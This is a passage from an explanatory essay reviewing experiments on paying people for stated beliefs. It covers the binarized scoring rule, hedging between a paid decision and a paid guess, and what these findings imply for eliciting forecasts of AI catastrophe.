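| Wason task, bar version | 59% | 62% | 28% |

Students with the larger bonus spent 39% more time per question on average, but they scored significantly higher only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the anchoring questions, raising the irrelevant number by ten still raised estimates by about five, whichever bonus was offered. The results rule out gains of more than about four points on the abstract problems, but gains of up to 14 or 18 points remain possible on the easier versions. The $1.30 bonus made little difference compared with no bonus, but that comparison is less reliable because everyone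 answered the unpaid questions first.

Enke and colleagues think most of these problems require "the right way of looking at the problem", which effort does not easily produce. The bat-and-ball question is different because anyone who doubts their first answer can check it. If the ball cost 10, the bat would cost 110 and the two together 120. A student who answers 80% to the cancer question has no such simple check, and can reread it many times without realising that the healthy women who test positive matter. Across all the tasks, each extra minute was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in the chance of being right.

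Experts did not expect the bonuses to have so little effect. The researchers asked 68 economists and students with training in experimental economics to predict the results. These forecasters expected performance to improve by about a quarter with the small bonus and by another quarter with the large one.

### Paying for accurate confidence

Stating a probability involves judging how much to trust one's own knowledge, and payment might improve that judgement even when it adds no knowledge. In *Reducing cheap talk?*, Bröder, Navarro‑Báez and Undorf (2025) tested this with memory. Participants saw 60 words, one at a time, and after each rated their chance, from 0 to 100%, of recalling it a few minutes later. Some could gain or lose up to 5 cents per word depending on the rating's accuracy.

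Someone paid only for accurate predictions could memorise six words, rate those at 100% and everything else at 0%, and collect the maximum. To prevent this, the researchers also paid everyone for recalling words, with 5 cents for the first, 6 for the second, 7 for the third and so on, so that deliberately forgetting a word almost never increased a person's earnings.

Payment made people overconfident in two experiments. In the first, which had 128 participants, those whose payment depended on their ratings gave an average rating of 50%, compared with 38% for the others, but they recalled no more words. The unpaid group's ratings were about right on average, while the paid group's were 14 points too high. A repeat with 129 people produced averages of 53% and 44%, again with no difference in recall.

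The researchers also measured discrimination, or how well people's ratings separated the words they would recall from those they would forget. They used a correlation that is 0 when the ratings don't predict recall and 1 when they sort the words perfectly. Payment raised it from 0.35 to 0.46 in the first experiment, but only from 0.34 to 0.38 in the repeat, which could easily be chance. Even when the mistake could cost them money, people still had the familiar illusion that they would remember words in large print better, although print size makes almost no difference.

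The payment formula had no squaring, so it was not a proper scoring rule and rewarded exaggeration in both directions. This makes the discrimination results harder to interpret, but it doesn't easily explain the overconfidence, because people recalled fewer than half the words and so had at least as much reason to exaggerate downward. Bröder and colleagues suggest instead that the prospect of winning money puts people in an optimistic mood. They cite experiments by Maël Lebreton and co-authors in which possible gains raised confidence and possible losses somewhat reduced it.

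### Effort-limited and knowledge-limited questions

In 1999 the economist Colin Camerer and the psychologist Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 studies of payment in experiments. As Bröder and colleagues summarise it, they concluded that payment helps only if it makes people try harder and trying harder improves performance on the task. The newer results mostly fit this conclusion. We can call a question effort-limited if more care, checking or searching would bring the person answering it closer to the truth, as the school spending question was for anyone with a search engine. A question is knowledge-limited if the person lacks the method or the evidence, so that more effort changes little, as with the abstract cancer problem for most of the Nairobi students.

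On the same question, one person's accuracy can be limited by effort and another's by knowledge. Healy cites an experiment by Ingrid Burfurd and Tom Wilkening in which people updated probabilities after seeing new evidence. Payment reduced errors among people with a basic grasp of Bayes's rule, the formula for such updating. Among people without that grasp, payment made no difference when the evidence called for a change of mind, and it made answers worse when the evidence was uninformative.

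This reasoning can become circular, since any question can be labelled effort-limited after payment turns out to help. The German researchers avoided this by encouraging people to search without paying them, and found that searching improved the answers. Few other studies include such a check, and the poor predictions about Nairobi suggest that even specialists can't reliably tell in advance which questions are effort-limited.

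Some results don't fit this distinction well. Drobot and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which payment had no effect on beliefs about the risk of recession or about unemployment. People can find expert forecasts of those as easily as forecasts of inflation, so payment should have helped there too. In the memory experiments, payment did harm, whereas the distinction implies only that it would do little good. The amount paid may also matter. Healy cites a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini on an IQ task, with the advice "pay enough or not at all".

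Business forecasts are a harder test, because they concern the future and the people making them have relevant evidence and a reason to care. For *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (2025), Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher collected sales forecasts from over 6,000 American firms over five years and compared them with the firms' actual revenue. All the forecasts carried some reward for accuracy, and the researchers raised it for a randomly chosen group. Accuracy in that group improved modestly at the time but not in later rounds. According to a Stanford summary of the paper, the higher rewards mainly reduced over-optimism.

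Payment leaves most of the error in place. *Rationalizing entrepreneurs' forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2022), an earlier version of the study with rewards of up to $400, found that only 13% of entrepreneurs could forecast their next three months' sales to within 10%. Consistent bias, such as over-optimism, made up 7.3% of the average squared error. The rest was noise, meaning misses in both directions. Some of the noise came from carelessness, since making people review their past sales also helped a little. Much of the remainder presumably came from things no owner could have known three months ahead.

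### Which kind of question is AI catastrophe?

For someone who has never considered whether AI might kill everyone, accuracy is limited partly by effort. Asked without warning, they may say 50% because they have no better answer; Healy lists studies in which unpaid answers clustered at 50% or 100%. Payment might lead them to read the main arguments, or to notice that a catastrophe by 2030 cannot be more likely than one by 2100. Both would improve their answers, and an hour's reading would probably achieve most of that improvement.

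Among people who have studied human extinction for years, accuracy seems to be limited mostly by a lack of knowledge. The firms had years of sales records and quarterly feedback on their errors, and they still forecast poorly. Forecasters of human extinction have no earlier cases to count and will never get that kind of feedback. Specialists disagree about how to reason from the existing evidence, and a larger reward would not show them whose reasoning is right.

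Payment could still change forecasts of human extinction. If the German survey is a guide, some people would look up a published estimate and repeat it. This is sensible for inflation, where professional forecasters have a record that anyone can check, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. The answers might therefore move closer together, as the inflation forecasts did, without becoming more accurate, so a narrower spread would not show that people knew more.

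## The binarized scoring rule: when explaining the payment makes reports worse

Payment can also fail to get people to report a belief they already hold, which looks like an easier task. Experimenters can rarely check whether a report is honest, because they don't know what people believe. One solution is to tell people the chance of an event and ask them to report it back. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tried this with the binarized scoring rule, which many economists regarded as the best payment scheme available. People who saw exactly how the payment worked gave the wrong number about twice as often as people who knew only that accurate answers paid best.

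### Paying in chances

The economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published the binarized scoring rule in 2013. Suppose someone reports a 70% chance of rain. If it rains, the squared error is 0.09. A computer then draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the number is above 0.09, the person wins a fixed prize, say $8, and otherwise they get nothing, so they have a 91% chance of winning. If it stays dry, the squared error is 0.49 and the chance of winning is 51%.

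Because the only possible payments are $8 and nothing, dislike of risk should no longer pull reports toward 50%. Everyone who prefers $8 to nothing should simply want the best chance of winning. With belief *p* and report *q*, that chance is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*p* − *q*)²,

which is highest when *q* = *p*. The risk-averse person who believed 10%, and did best to report 17% under the quadratic payment, now has a 91% chance of the prize if they report 10% and about 90.5% if they report 17%.

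The argument assumes that people correctly weight the chance of winning in each case by their own belief that the case will arise, as Healy and Kagel point out in a set of lecture slides. The table shows this calculation for someone who knows that a red urn is 80% likely and a blue one 20%.

| Report for red | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
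| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The honest report is best, but only by a small margin. Lowering it from 80% to 70% loses 5 points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. Someone who looks only at the two middle columns, without weighting them by how likely each color is, could easily think the lower report is better.

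### Reporting a known chance

Danz and his co-authors recruited 299 students at the University of Pittsburgh and divided them into five groups. In each of ten rounds, a student learned that the chance of a red urn was 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 in ten, and then reported that chance without having to calculate anything. All the students heard that giving their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning $8. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment.

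One group saw the chances of winning in both cases for any report they considered, much like the two middle columns above. A second group saw these too and had a calculator that worked out the overall chance. A third saw no figures, and a fourth received only a verbal description of how the computer would award the prize. The last group started without figures but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them.

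| What people knew about the payment | Wrong reports, all rounds | When the true chance was 50% | When it was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full figures | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Full figures and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| The same, with a verbal description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Figures after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
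| Figures after each round: last two rounds | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% |

An earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reported that when people saw the full payment figures, error rates were above 40% and only 15% of people consistently told the truth. The published article also reports both results. Among people who knew only that accuracy paid best, 50% gave the right number in every round.

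A report counts as wrong here if it differs at all from the stated chance, even by a one-point slip on the slider. But such slips don't explain the pattern. In the group with full figures, wrong reports were off by about 17 points on average. Even if errors of up to five points count as correct, that group was wrong 40.6% of the time when the true chance was not 50%.

The errors were also more often toward 50% than away from it. When the true chance was not 50%, people who saw the full figures moved their report toward 50% in 28.3% of cases and toward the nearer extreme in 17.2%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference between groups is much clearer, because people who saw no figures moved only 5.8% of their reports toward 50%.

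Dislike of risk doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers measured each student's attitude to risk separately, and it did not predict who misreported. After the experiment, some students explained that they had stayed at or near 50% because that report gave them a 75% chance of the $8 whichever urn came up. In the group with full figures, 70% said they had always reported their most accurate guess, compared with 85% of those who had seen no figures. So at least some students knew the right number and deliberately reported another, which makes this a failure of honesty.

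Others probably misjudged which report would pay best. The calculator reduced errors, and Danz and colleagues use the size of the reduction to estimate roughly why people with full figures gave wrong reports, excluding cases where the true chance was 50%. About 38% of these wrong reports would have occurred without any figures. Another 25% came from failing to combine the two chances, and the remaining 37% came from something else about the payment, such as wanting a decent chance of winning in either case.

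The students also revised their estimates after seeing coloured balls drawn from the urn, which is closer to what forecasters do. Few got the calculation exactly right, so the researchers measured how often students answered exactly 50% when the correct answer was well away from it. They did so 11.6% of the time with full payment figures and 2.9% of the time without them.

### The payoffs on their own

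The students may have found it odd to report a number they had just read. To rule out this explanation, the researchers gave 162 other people the same payoffs without mentioning beliefs. Each person chose one of 11 pairs of lottery tickets, with one red and one blue ticket in each pair. In one pair, the red ticket had a 100% chance of winning and the blue ticket had none. In the next, the chances were 99% and 19%, and so on. A random draw would decide which ticket counted, with a 20% chance of red in one decision and 30% in the other.

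Most people did not choose the pair with the best overall chance. When red had a 20% chance of counting, 50.6% chose a pair nearer the middle than the best one and 19.8% chose a more extreme pair, so at most 30% chose the best. When red had a 30% chance, 38.3% chose a pair nearer the middle and 18.5% chose a more extreme one.

Nobody told these participants that one pair was better than the others, whereas everyone in the main experiment heard that accuracy paid best. Their choices may therefore exaggerate how badly people do when they have that advice. They still undermine the theory behind the rule, which assumes that people will recognise the best pair and want it. The binarized rule failed both of the minimum tests that Danz and colleagues propose for any payment scheme: explaining the payment should make reports more truthful, and most people who choose directly among the payoffs should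 pick the one that is best in theory.

### Consequences and replications

Distorted reports can change the conclusion of a study. Danz and his co-authors repeated a well-known experiment by Muriel Niederle and Vesterlund, in which people add two-digit numbers and choose between a fixed rate per answer and a tournament that pays only the winner. The original study found that men entered the tournament more often than women, partly because they were more confident of winning. The repeat involved 142 students at another university. Among those who weren't shown the payment figures, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with similar scores did. Among those who were shown the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. A researcher who saw only the second result might conclude that confidence had nothing to do with who competes.

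This evidence is less secure than the urn experiment. The two gaps differ by 11 points, but the standard errors in the article imply a standard error of about 8 points for that difference, so it could be chance. If the figures pull everyone's stated beliefs toward the middle, we would expect a difference in this direction, because the men's beliefs started further from the middle.

There is little independent confirmation. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and again found the pull toward the middle. Their reanalysis makes an error in the original analysis less likely but adds no new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment using the known odds of the British National Lottery. He hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference but got eight,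 too few to draw any conclusion.

### Small probabilities

A misreport lowers the chance of winning by the squared gap between belief and report, (*p* − *q*)². Someone who believes 30% and reports 50% gives up 4 percentage points, worth 32 cents of an $8 prize. In the urn experiment, each guess had only a one in 15 chance of counting for money, so the expected loss was about 2 cents. Someone who believes 1% and reports 10% gives up 0.81 points, or 6.5 cents if the guess is certain to count.

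The binarized scoring rule is a poor way to measure beliefs about rare disasters. A 1% chance of catastrophe calls for very different precautions from a one in a million chance, but someone who believes one figure and reports the other lowers their chance of winning the prize by only about 0.01 percentage points, which is worth less than a tenth of a cent. Almost any other motive could outweigh that, including a wish to sound calm or worried.

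The reward for research is just as small. Suppose someone puts the chance of a disaster at 1%, and an hour's reading would move their estimate to either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability. The reading would raise their chance of winning the prize by 0.0081 percentage points, so the prize would have to be over $12,000 for that increase to be worth a dollar.

A pull toward 50% also distorts small probabilities the most. Danz and colleagues estimate that when the true chance was 20% or 80%, the average report was like a weighted average, with 29% of the weight on 50% and the rest on the true chance. If the same weights applied to a belief of 1%, the average report would be about 15%. The experiment didn't test known chances below 20%, so that figure may be far too high. When the coloured balls showed for certain which urn they came from, people correctly reported 0% or 100% in 84.5% of cases,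 which suggests that the pull weakens when people are sure.

A logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, distinguishes better between small probabilities. It takes the natural logarithm of the probability that a person gave to whatever actually happened. If a disaster occurs, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores −4.6 and one who gave it one in a million scores −13.8. The quadratic penalties for the same two forecasts are 0.98 and 0.999998, which are almost identical. For a person with belief *p* who reports *q*, the expected loss under the logarithmic score is

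*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

| Belief | Report | Expected loss, quadratic | Expected loss, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.082 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 1% | One in a million | 0.0001 | 0.082 |
| One in a million | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

The two columns use different units, so losses can only be compared within a column. Under the logarithmic score, a person who believes 1% and reports one in a million loses as much as one who believes 30% and reports 50%. Under the quadratic score, the first person loses only 1/400 as much as the second. The logarithmic score also penalizes exaggerating a tiny risk, but less than hiding a real one.

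The drawback of the logarithmic rule is that its penalty has no limit, so someone who reports 0% for an event that then happens owes an infinite amount. An experimenter who wants to pay in chances of a prize has to restrict the reports, for example to between 0.1% and 99.9%, and rescale the score to a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who believes 1% but reports 10% then lowers their chance of winning by 1.03 percentage points, only slightly more than the 0.81 under the quadratic rule. Reporting 0.1% with the same belief lowers it by 0.2 points, which is 25 times the quadratic penalty but worth less than two cents with an $8 prize. The logarithmic rule strengthens the incentive to report accurately near 0% and 100%, but the incentive is still small when the prize is small.

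### Comparisons with simply asking

Every group in the urn experiment was paid, so the experiment shows that explaining the payment did harm, but not whether paying was better than not paying. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) made that comparison with 470 American workers on Mechanical Turk. One group received a flat 20 cents for each part of the survey, however they answered. Another could win 40 cents under the binarized rule.

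The remaining group could win 40 cents under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which turns a report into a choice between two bets. Suppose a participant reports a 28% chance that a statement is true, and the computer draws a number from 0 to 100. If the draw is 28 or lower, the participant bets on the statement and wins if it is true. If the draw is higher, say 60, they instead get a lottery with a 60% chance of winning. A participant who reports honestly always gets the bet they think is more likely to win. The penalty for a misreport has the same form as under the binarized rule but is half as large.

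When the questions were about dice and other random events with known odds, the three groups were equally accurate on average, although payment tied to accuracy did help participants with less education. The lack of a general improvement is not surprising, because the stakes were tiny. Only one of the five answers about random events counted for the bonus, so a person who believed 30% and reported 50% under the binarized rule gave up about a third of a cent. Many participants also struggled with probability. Before hearing about the payment, 18% got none of six simple probability questions right.

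The schemes made more difference to questions about facts and about what other people knew. The flat-fee group answered exactly 50% most often and the binarized-rule group least often. In the urn experiment, the binarized rule had drawn people toward the middle, but Burdea and Woon knew of that result and deliberately left out the detailed figures. They gave people a verbal description instead and told them that accuracy paid best. They suggest that the payment made people think enough to form a view, and under the binarized rule their answers tended to move from 50% in the right direction.

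More recent results are less favourable to the rule. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, again compared the binarized rule and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method with unpaid answers. According to a summary by their research network, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, neither method improved average accuracy, and the binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than asking without payment. People who were better with numbers made smaller errors under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, but not under the binarized rule.

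A complex rule has drawbacks even when it doesn't make the answers worse. In *Experimental methods*, a survey of ways to elicit beliefs, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) class the binarized rule as "very complex" and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method as somewhat less so. Burdea and Woon's results suggest the opposite order, although the comprehension questions for the two methods were not identical. Their participants answered 73% of the questions about the binarized rule correctly at the first attempt, but only 47% of those about the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method.

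Economists read the older laboratory studies differently. Danz and colleagues say that payment generally works better than no payment, and that proper scoring rules work better than improper ones. Burdea and Woon say that payment makes people's reported beliefs better at predicting what they do next, but no closer to the truth. They disagree partly about what counts as better. If people act on the beliefs they report, that is some evidence of honesty but not of accuracy, and even the evidence of honesty is limited because they may also be trying to look consistent.

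### Saying less, or asking for less

Some evidence still favors the binarized rule. Hossain and Okui's own experiments found that it did better than the quadratic payment it was meant to replace, and Healy and Kagel cite them as evidence that paying in chances works for scoring rules, even though it has failed in other kinds of experiment. This is compatible with the Pittsburgh results, because a rule can improve on its predecessor and still distort reports. When Danz and his co-authors tested the quadratic payment online, giving participants full figures also made reports worse, raising errors for chances other than 50% from 25.6% to 39.2%.

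The simplest remedy is to tell people that accuracy pays best and leave out the figures. In the urn experiment this gave the lowest error rate. The researchers promised the payment details to anyone who asked at the end, and only one of the 60 students did. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about recommending this remedy, because economists pay people so that those who understand the incentives will tell the truth. If people answer honestly only because they trust the experimenter's advice, the $8 may have very little effect. An unpaid group that was simply asked to be accurate would have helped to show whether it does.

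In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the incentives in the most popular schemes discourage truthful reports. The urn experiment supports this for people who know the payoffs in detail, but it doesn't show that an experimenter who withholds those details would do better without a prize. Hiding the payoffs wouldn't work in betting or trading, because nobody can sensibly accept a bet without knowing the odds.

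Another possibility is to ask for less precision and make mistakes cost more. Niederle and Vesterlund's original study paid people $1 for correctly naming their rank in a group of four, which left no middle answer to choose. For a rare event, an experimenter could offer a choice between $8 if the event happens and a 1% chance of $8. Someone who thinks the event has a 0.1% chance would lower their chance of winning by 0.9 percentage points if they chose wrongly, over a hundred times the loss from reporting 1% under the binarized rule. The choice shows only whether they put the event's chance above or below 1%, but that would be enough for many decisions about precautions.

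## Paying for a decision and a guess together: the hedging experiments

The students who reported the chance of a red urn had no other money that depended on its color. But in many experiments, economists pay people both for making a decision and for guessing how it will turn out. Together, the two payments can make a false guess the safest choice, much as Noah Smith's two inflation bets protected him whatever happened to prices.

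Suppose a player trusts a partner and earns $10 if the partner cooperates, but nothing if the partner defects. The experimenter also pays her $10 for guessing the partner's move correctly. If she guesses that the partner will cooperate, she ends up with either $20 or nothing. If she guesses defection, she gets $10 whatever the partner does, either from the trust or from the guess.

If she cares only about expected money, she will guess whichever move she thinks is more likely. Economists often represent dislike of risk by supposing that a person values *x* dollars at *x*¹⁻ʳ, where *r* is 0 for someone who doesn't mind risk and 0.5 for the square-root person in the earlier examples. If she puts the chance of cooperation at *p*, she prefers to guess defection when

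10¹⁻ʳ > *p* × 20¹⁻ʳ, which is the same as *r* > 1 + log₂ *p*.

| Her belief that the partner will cooperate | She guesses defection if *r* is above |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.14 |
| 60% | 0.26 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.85 |

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) give a similar example in *Belief elicitation in experiments* and report that experiments commonly find values of *r* between 0.3 and 0.5. A typical player who thinks cooperation is 60% likely will therefore guess defection. A researcher who believes her guess will conclude that she trusted a partner she expected to defect, and may mistake her for a generous person.

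The payment for guessing can also change the decision. Suppose the square-root player puts the chance of cooperation at 55% and could keep $5 instead of trusting her partner. She would keep the $5 if guesses were unpaid, but when they are paid, she does slightly better to trust the partner and guess defection, which guarantees her $10.

Experimenters often try to limit hedging by paying little for guesses. Blanco and colleagues point out that small payments can't eliminate it, and in this example they make it worse. If a correct guess pays only $1, the square-root player guesses defection unless she is at least 87% sure of cooperation, because the dollar is worth most to her when she would otherwise leave with nothing.

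### Hidden and obvious opportunities

To test whether people do this, Blanco and colleagues had 60 students in London play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves before the other. The first mover could end the game with 10 points for each player, or cooperate. If she cooperated, her partner could cooperate too, which gave them 14 points each, or exploit her, which gave her 7 and the partner 17. Each student also guessed how many of the nine others in the room would cooperate in return, and could earn up to 15 points for accuracy under a quadratic scoring rule.

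Half the students were paid for both the decision and the guess. For the rest, a random draw decided which of the two would pay, at double the exchange rate, so they couldn't use one to insure against the other. The first group showed no sign of hedging, which would have led them to cooperate more or to guess more pessimistically after cooperating. As first movers, 16 of 30 cooperated when both tasks paid and 17 of 30 when only one did. Those who cooperated guessed that, on average, 6.13 of the nine others would cooperate in return when both tasks paid, and 6.18 when only one did.

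Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards. But with 30 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a 20-point change in cooperation. The chance to hedge was also hard to spot and worth little, since hedging would have paid only for students nearly undecided about whether to cooperate.

The researchers then made hedging as obvious as they could. In Copenhagen, 114 students played a game in which two people each chose X or Y. If they chose different letters, the one with X got 16 points and the one with Y got 14. Otherwise, both got nothing. Each student also guessed the partner's choice and said how sure they were, and a fully confident guess earned 15 points if correct. A student who chose X and confidently guessed that the partner would also choose X was guaranteed at least 15 points.

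When both tasks paid, 13 of 40 students hedged by choosing a letter and confidently guessing that their partner would choose the same one. When only one task paid, 12 of 74 made the same kind of choice and guess, mostly because they were confused or choosing at random. The difference is only borderline significant, but the questionnaires support it. Of the 40 students paid for both tasks, 15 explained how hedging worked, compared with 2 of the 74 paid for only one.

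Some participants who saw that they could hedge chose not to. A few said they preferred to take the risk. Others expected most people to hedge by choosing X, so they chose Y, guessed X, and hoped to win 29 points. Their guesses were honest, but they were predicting behavior that the payment had encouraged.

How easily people can see a hedge seems to matter more than how much it is worth. In another version of the experiment, the researchers added an obviously safe guess. Many students took it, and hedging almost disappeared, even though hedging was the better way to avoid risk.

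Asking people for guesses can change their behavior even when they aren't hedging. Blanco and colleagues cite a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Rachel Croson in which asking people for their beliefs, without payment, made them more likely to defect. In 2010, Simon Gächter and Elke Renner studied public-goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to put into a shared pot that the experimenter enlarges and divides among them. Asking for guesses about others' contributions without payment did not significantly change what people contributed. Paying for the guesses made them more accurate, but people who earned money for guessing also tended to contribute more, so their guesses were about a somewhat different game.

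### Larger payments and outside bonuses

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested how people report probabilities when they already stand to gain from the event they are predicting. In Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, 301 current and former university students made choices about 30 possible results of rolling two ten-sided dice. Each choice corresponded to a reported probability, and a quadratic score paid up to 4,000 CFA francs (about $9). Because the events had known probabilities, the researchers could directly measure the bias in the reported ones.

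One group could earn ten times as much, with a top payment slightly above a graduate's monthly starting salary. Their reports were more biased, as we would expect if people become more cautious, relative to the sums involved, as the sums grow. Another group received a flat fee and imagined the larger payments. Their answers were noisier but less biased.

Two other groups received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened, whatever they reported. They reported significantly lower probabilities than people without a bonus. Someone who will get 8,000 francs if the event happens has more use for extra money if it doesn't, and a lower report pays more in that case. By the same calculation as in the earlier examples, someone with square-root utility who believes the probability is 50% would do best to report about 37% with the larger bonus.

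The remaining groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on the event. The more they bet, the more biased their reports were. In theory, a side bet can make the report useless. Suppose a winning bet earns *k* francs for each franc staked. Let *m*₁ be the value of an extra franc to the bettor if the event happens, and *m*₀ its value if it doesn't. Under the quadratic score, raising the report *q* slightly brings a gain proportional to 1 − *q* if the event happens and a loss proportional to *q* if it doesn't. A person with belief *p* therefore chooses the report and the bet so that

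*p*(1 − *q*)*m*₁ = (1 − *p*)*q* *m*₀ and *p* *k* *m*₁ = (1 − *p*)*m*₀.

Dividing the left equation by the right one gives (1 − *q*)/*k* = *q*, so *q* = 1/(1 + *k*), which doesn't depend on the belief. If a winning bet earns one franc per franc staked, anyone who bets some but not all of the money should report 50%, because they adjust the bet to their belief and use the report to even out their winnings. With the sums offered in Ouagadougou, someone with square-root utility should report 50% whether they believe 52% or 58%. Armantier and Treich found that reports generally moved in the directions their theory predicted, though not always by the predicted amounts.

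### Paying for one task at random

The standard fix, which Blanco and colleagues used in their comparison groups, is to pay for either the decision or the guess, chosen at random. In the example at the start, a player who trusts her partner and guesses defection then has a 50% chance of winning $10. If she guesses cooperation, her chance is *p*, so the honest guess is better whenever she thinks cooperation is more likely than not, however much she dislikes risk.

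Paying for only one of the two tasks, drawn at random, doesn't stop everyone from hedging. Ten students across the Copenhagen experiments understood the random draw but still chose a letter and guessed that their partner would choose the same one. They wanted to be certain of being right in one task, which gave them a known 50% chance of being paid, rather than rely on their uncertain estimate of what a stranger would do. Economists call this preference for known odds over unknown ones ambiguity aversion.

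Paying for one task at random also doesn't help when a person can change the event they are being asked about. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, give the example of someone who answers a multiple-choice question and then states the probability that the answer was correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that a correct answer pays $2 and the stated probability earns up to $10 under a quadratic score. A student who gives two answers a 50% chance each expects $1 from picking one of them and $7.50 from honestly reporting 50%. If she picks an answer she knows is wrong and reports 0%, she gets nothing for the answer and $10 for the report. When a coin toss decides which task pays, she expects $5 from deliberately failing and $4.25 from doing her best.

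The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method solves the problem here by using a different payment formula. An honest person's chance of winning the prize is (1 + *p*²)/2, where *p* is the chance that the answer is correct, so it rises with *p*. The student has a 62.5% chance if she picks a plausible answer and 50% if she picks one she knows is wrong, so she has no reason to fail on purpose.

Pęski and Stewart show that for some questions, no payment formula can always make honest answers people's best choice while leaving their best decisions unchanged. If two decisions are equally good without the extra payment, they must remain equally good with it, or the payment will tip people toward one of them. An experimenter can always meet this condition by asking people what they expect to earn from their decision, or what they would pay to swap it for the one that turns out best. In a test that rewards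 each correct answer, the experimenter can pay people for predicting how many they got right, but not for stating the chance that they passed a fixed mark.

Many published experiments fail this test, including Niederle and Vesterlund's tournament study, which paid people for correctly guessing their rank in a group of four. Someone with little hope of winning the tournament could deliberately solve very few sums and then collect the bonus for guessing that they came last. Pęski and Stewart's result shows that this incentive exists, but not that anyone acted on it. The Copenhagen results suggest that few people would notice it unless the payoffs made it obvious.

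### Betting on oneself

A payment scheme that doesn't affect the decision can still distort the reported belief if people enjoy some bets more than others. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, asked 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich to estimate their chance of scoring in the top half on a logic quiz. One group reported under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, in which giving a higher number made their prize more likely to depend on their quiz score instead of a random lottery. Anyone who likes being rewarded for their own ability therefore had a reason to overstate their chances.

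The other group faced the same choice, except that the alternative to the quiz also depended on their own performance. It paid only if they had succeeded in a randomly chosen round of an earlier memory task, and the researchers adjusted the prize to keep the odds comparable. On average, these students put their chance of reaching the top half at 54.5%, compared with 64.2% in the group whose alternative was a lottery.

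Since only half of people can be in the top half, an average of 64.2% looks like overconfidence of about 14 points. Benoît and colleagues attribute at least 68% of this to deliberate exaggeration, and estimate that people inflated their true beliefs by about 18% for the pleasure of betting on themselves. These estimates assume that success in the memory task is as satisfying as success in the quiz, although the students had already finished the quiz. They also assume that the students understood the more complicated scheme equally well, though they did have to answer five questions about it correctly before continuing.

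In a second experiment, people liked betting that they had done well but disliked betting that they had done badly, even when they had tried their best. Benoît and colleagues argue that the same preference could affect beliefs about outside events. Someone who reports an 80% chance of rain has in effect predicted rain, and may enjoy being paid for being right. Paying for one task at random doesn't remove this motive, because it would exist even if the guess were the only task.

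### People with a job, savings or a cause in AI

An experimenter can stop paying for a decision, but can't remove a stake that someone already has in the outcome, such as shares or a career. Blanco and colleagues cite the economist Edi Karni's example of a surgeon who predicts the outcome of an operation her reputation depends on. They also cite a proof by Karni and Zvi Safra that, in theory, such interests make it impossible to guarantee a truthful report.

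Consider an investor and a safety campaigner who both put the chance of a serious AI accident in the next two years at 10%. Suppose that the investor has $400,000, mostly in AI companies, and that an accident would reduce it to $100,000. The campaigner would have $50,000 without an accident and $200,000 with one, because donations and speaking fees would pour in. Each can buy or sell a small contract that pays $1 if the accident happens. With *m*₁ and *m*₀ now the value of an extra dollar with and without an accident, the most that either should pay for it is

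*p* *m*₁ / (*p* *m*₁ + (1 − *p*)*m*₀).

For someone whose utility is the square root of wealth, an extra dollar is worth twice as much when wealth is a quarter as large. The investor should therefore pay up to 18 cents for the contract and the campaigner only about 5. At a price of 10 cents, the investor would bet on an accident and the campaigner would bet against it. An observer who took their maximum prices as their beliefs would conclude that the investor thinks an accident more than three times as likely as the campaigner does, although they agree on the probability. Smaller bets wouldn't remove this gap, because the size of the bet doesn't appear in the formula.

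Other motives push each of them back toward their usual side. The investor may want to show confidence in companies whose value depends on it, or may enjoy betting on her own judgment. The campaigner may want to show that she means her warnings. She may also plan to spend any winnings on her cause, and expect the money to achieve more after an accident, when governments are paying attention.

The laboratory results suggest that the investor is more likely to hedge than the campaigner. People hedged when the opportunity was obvious, and someone with most of her savings in AI shares would almost certainly notice that an accident would lose her money. The campaigner is less likely to notice that an accident would raise her income, so her bets probably lean toward danger. An observer who knew the investor's holdings could infer a belief of about 10% from her price of 18 cents, but only by assuming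 how much she dislikes risk and that she had no other reason to bet.

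## Real money, play money and plain questions in forecasting contests

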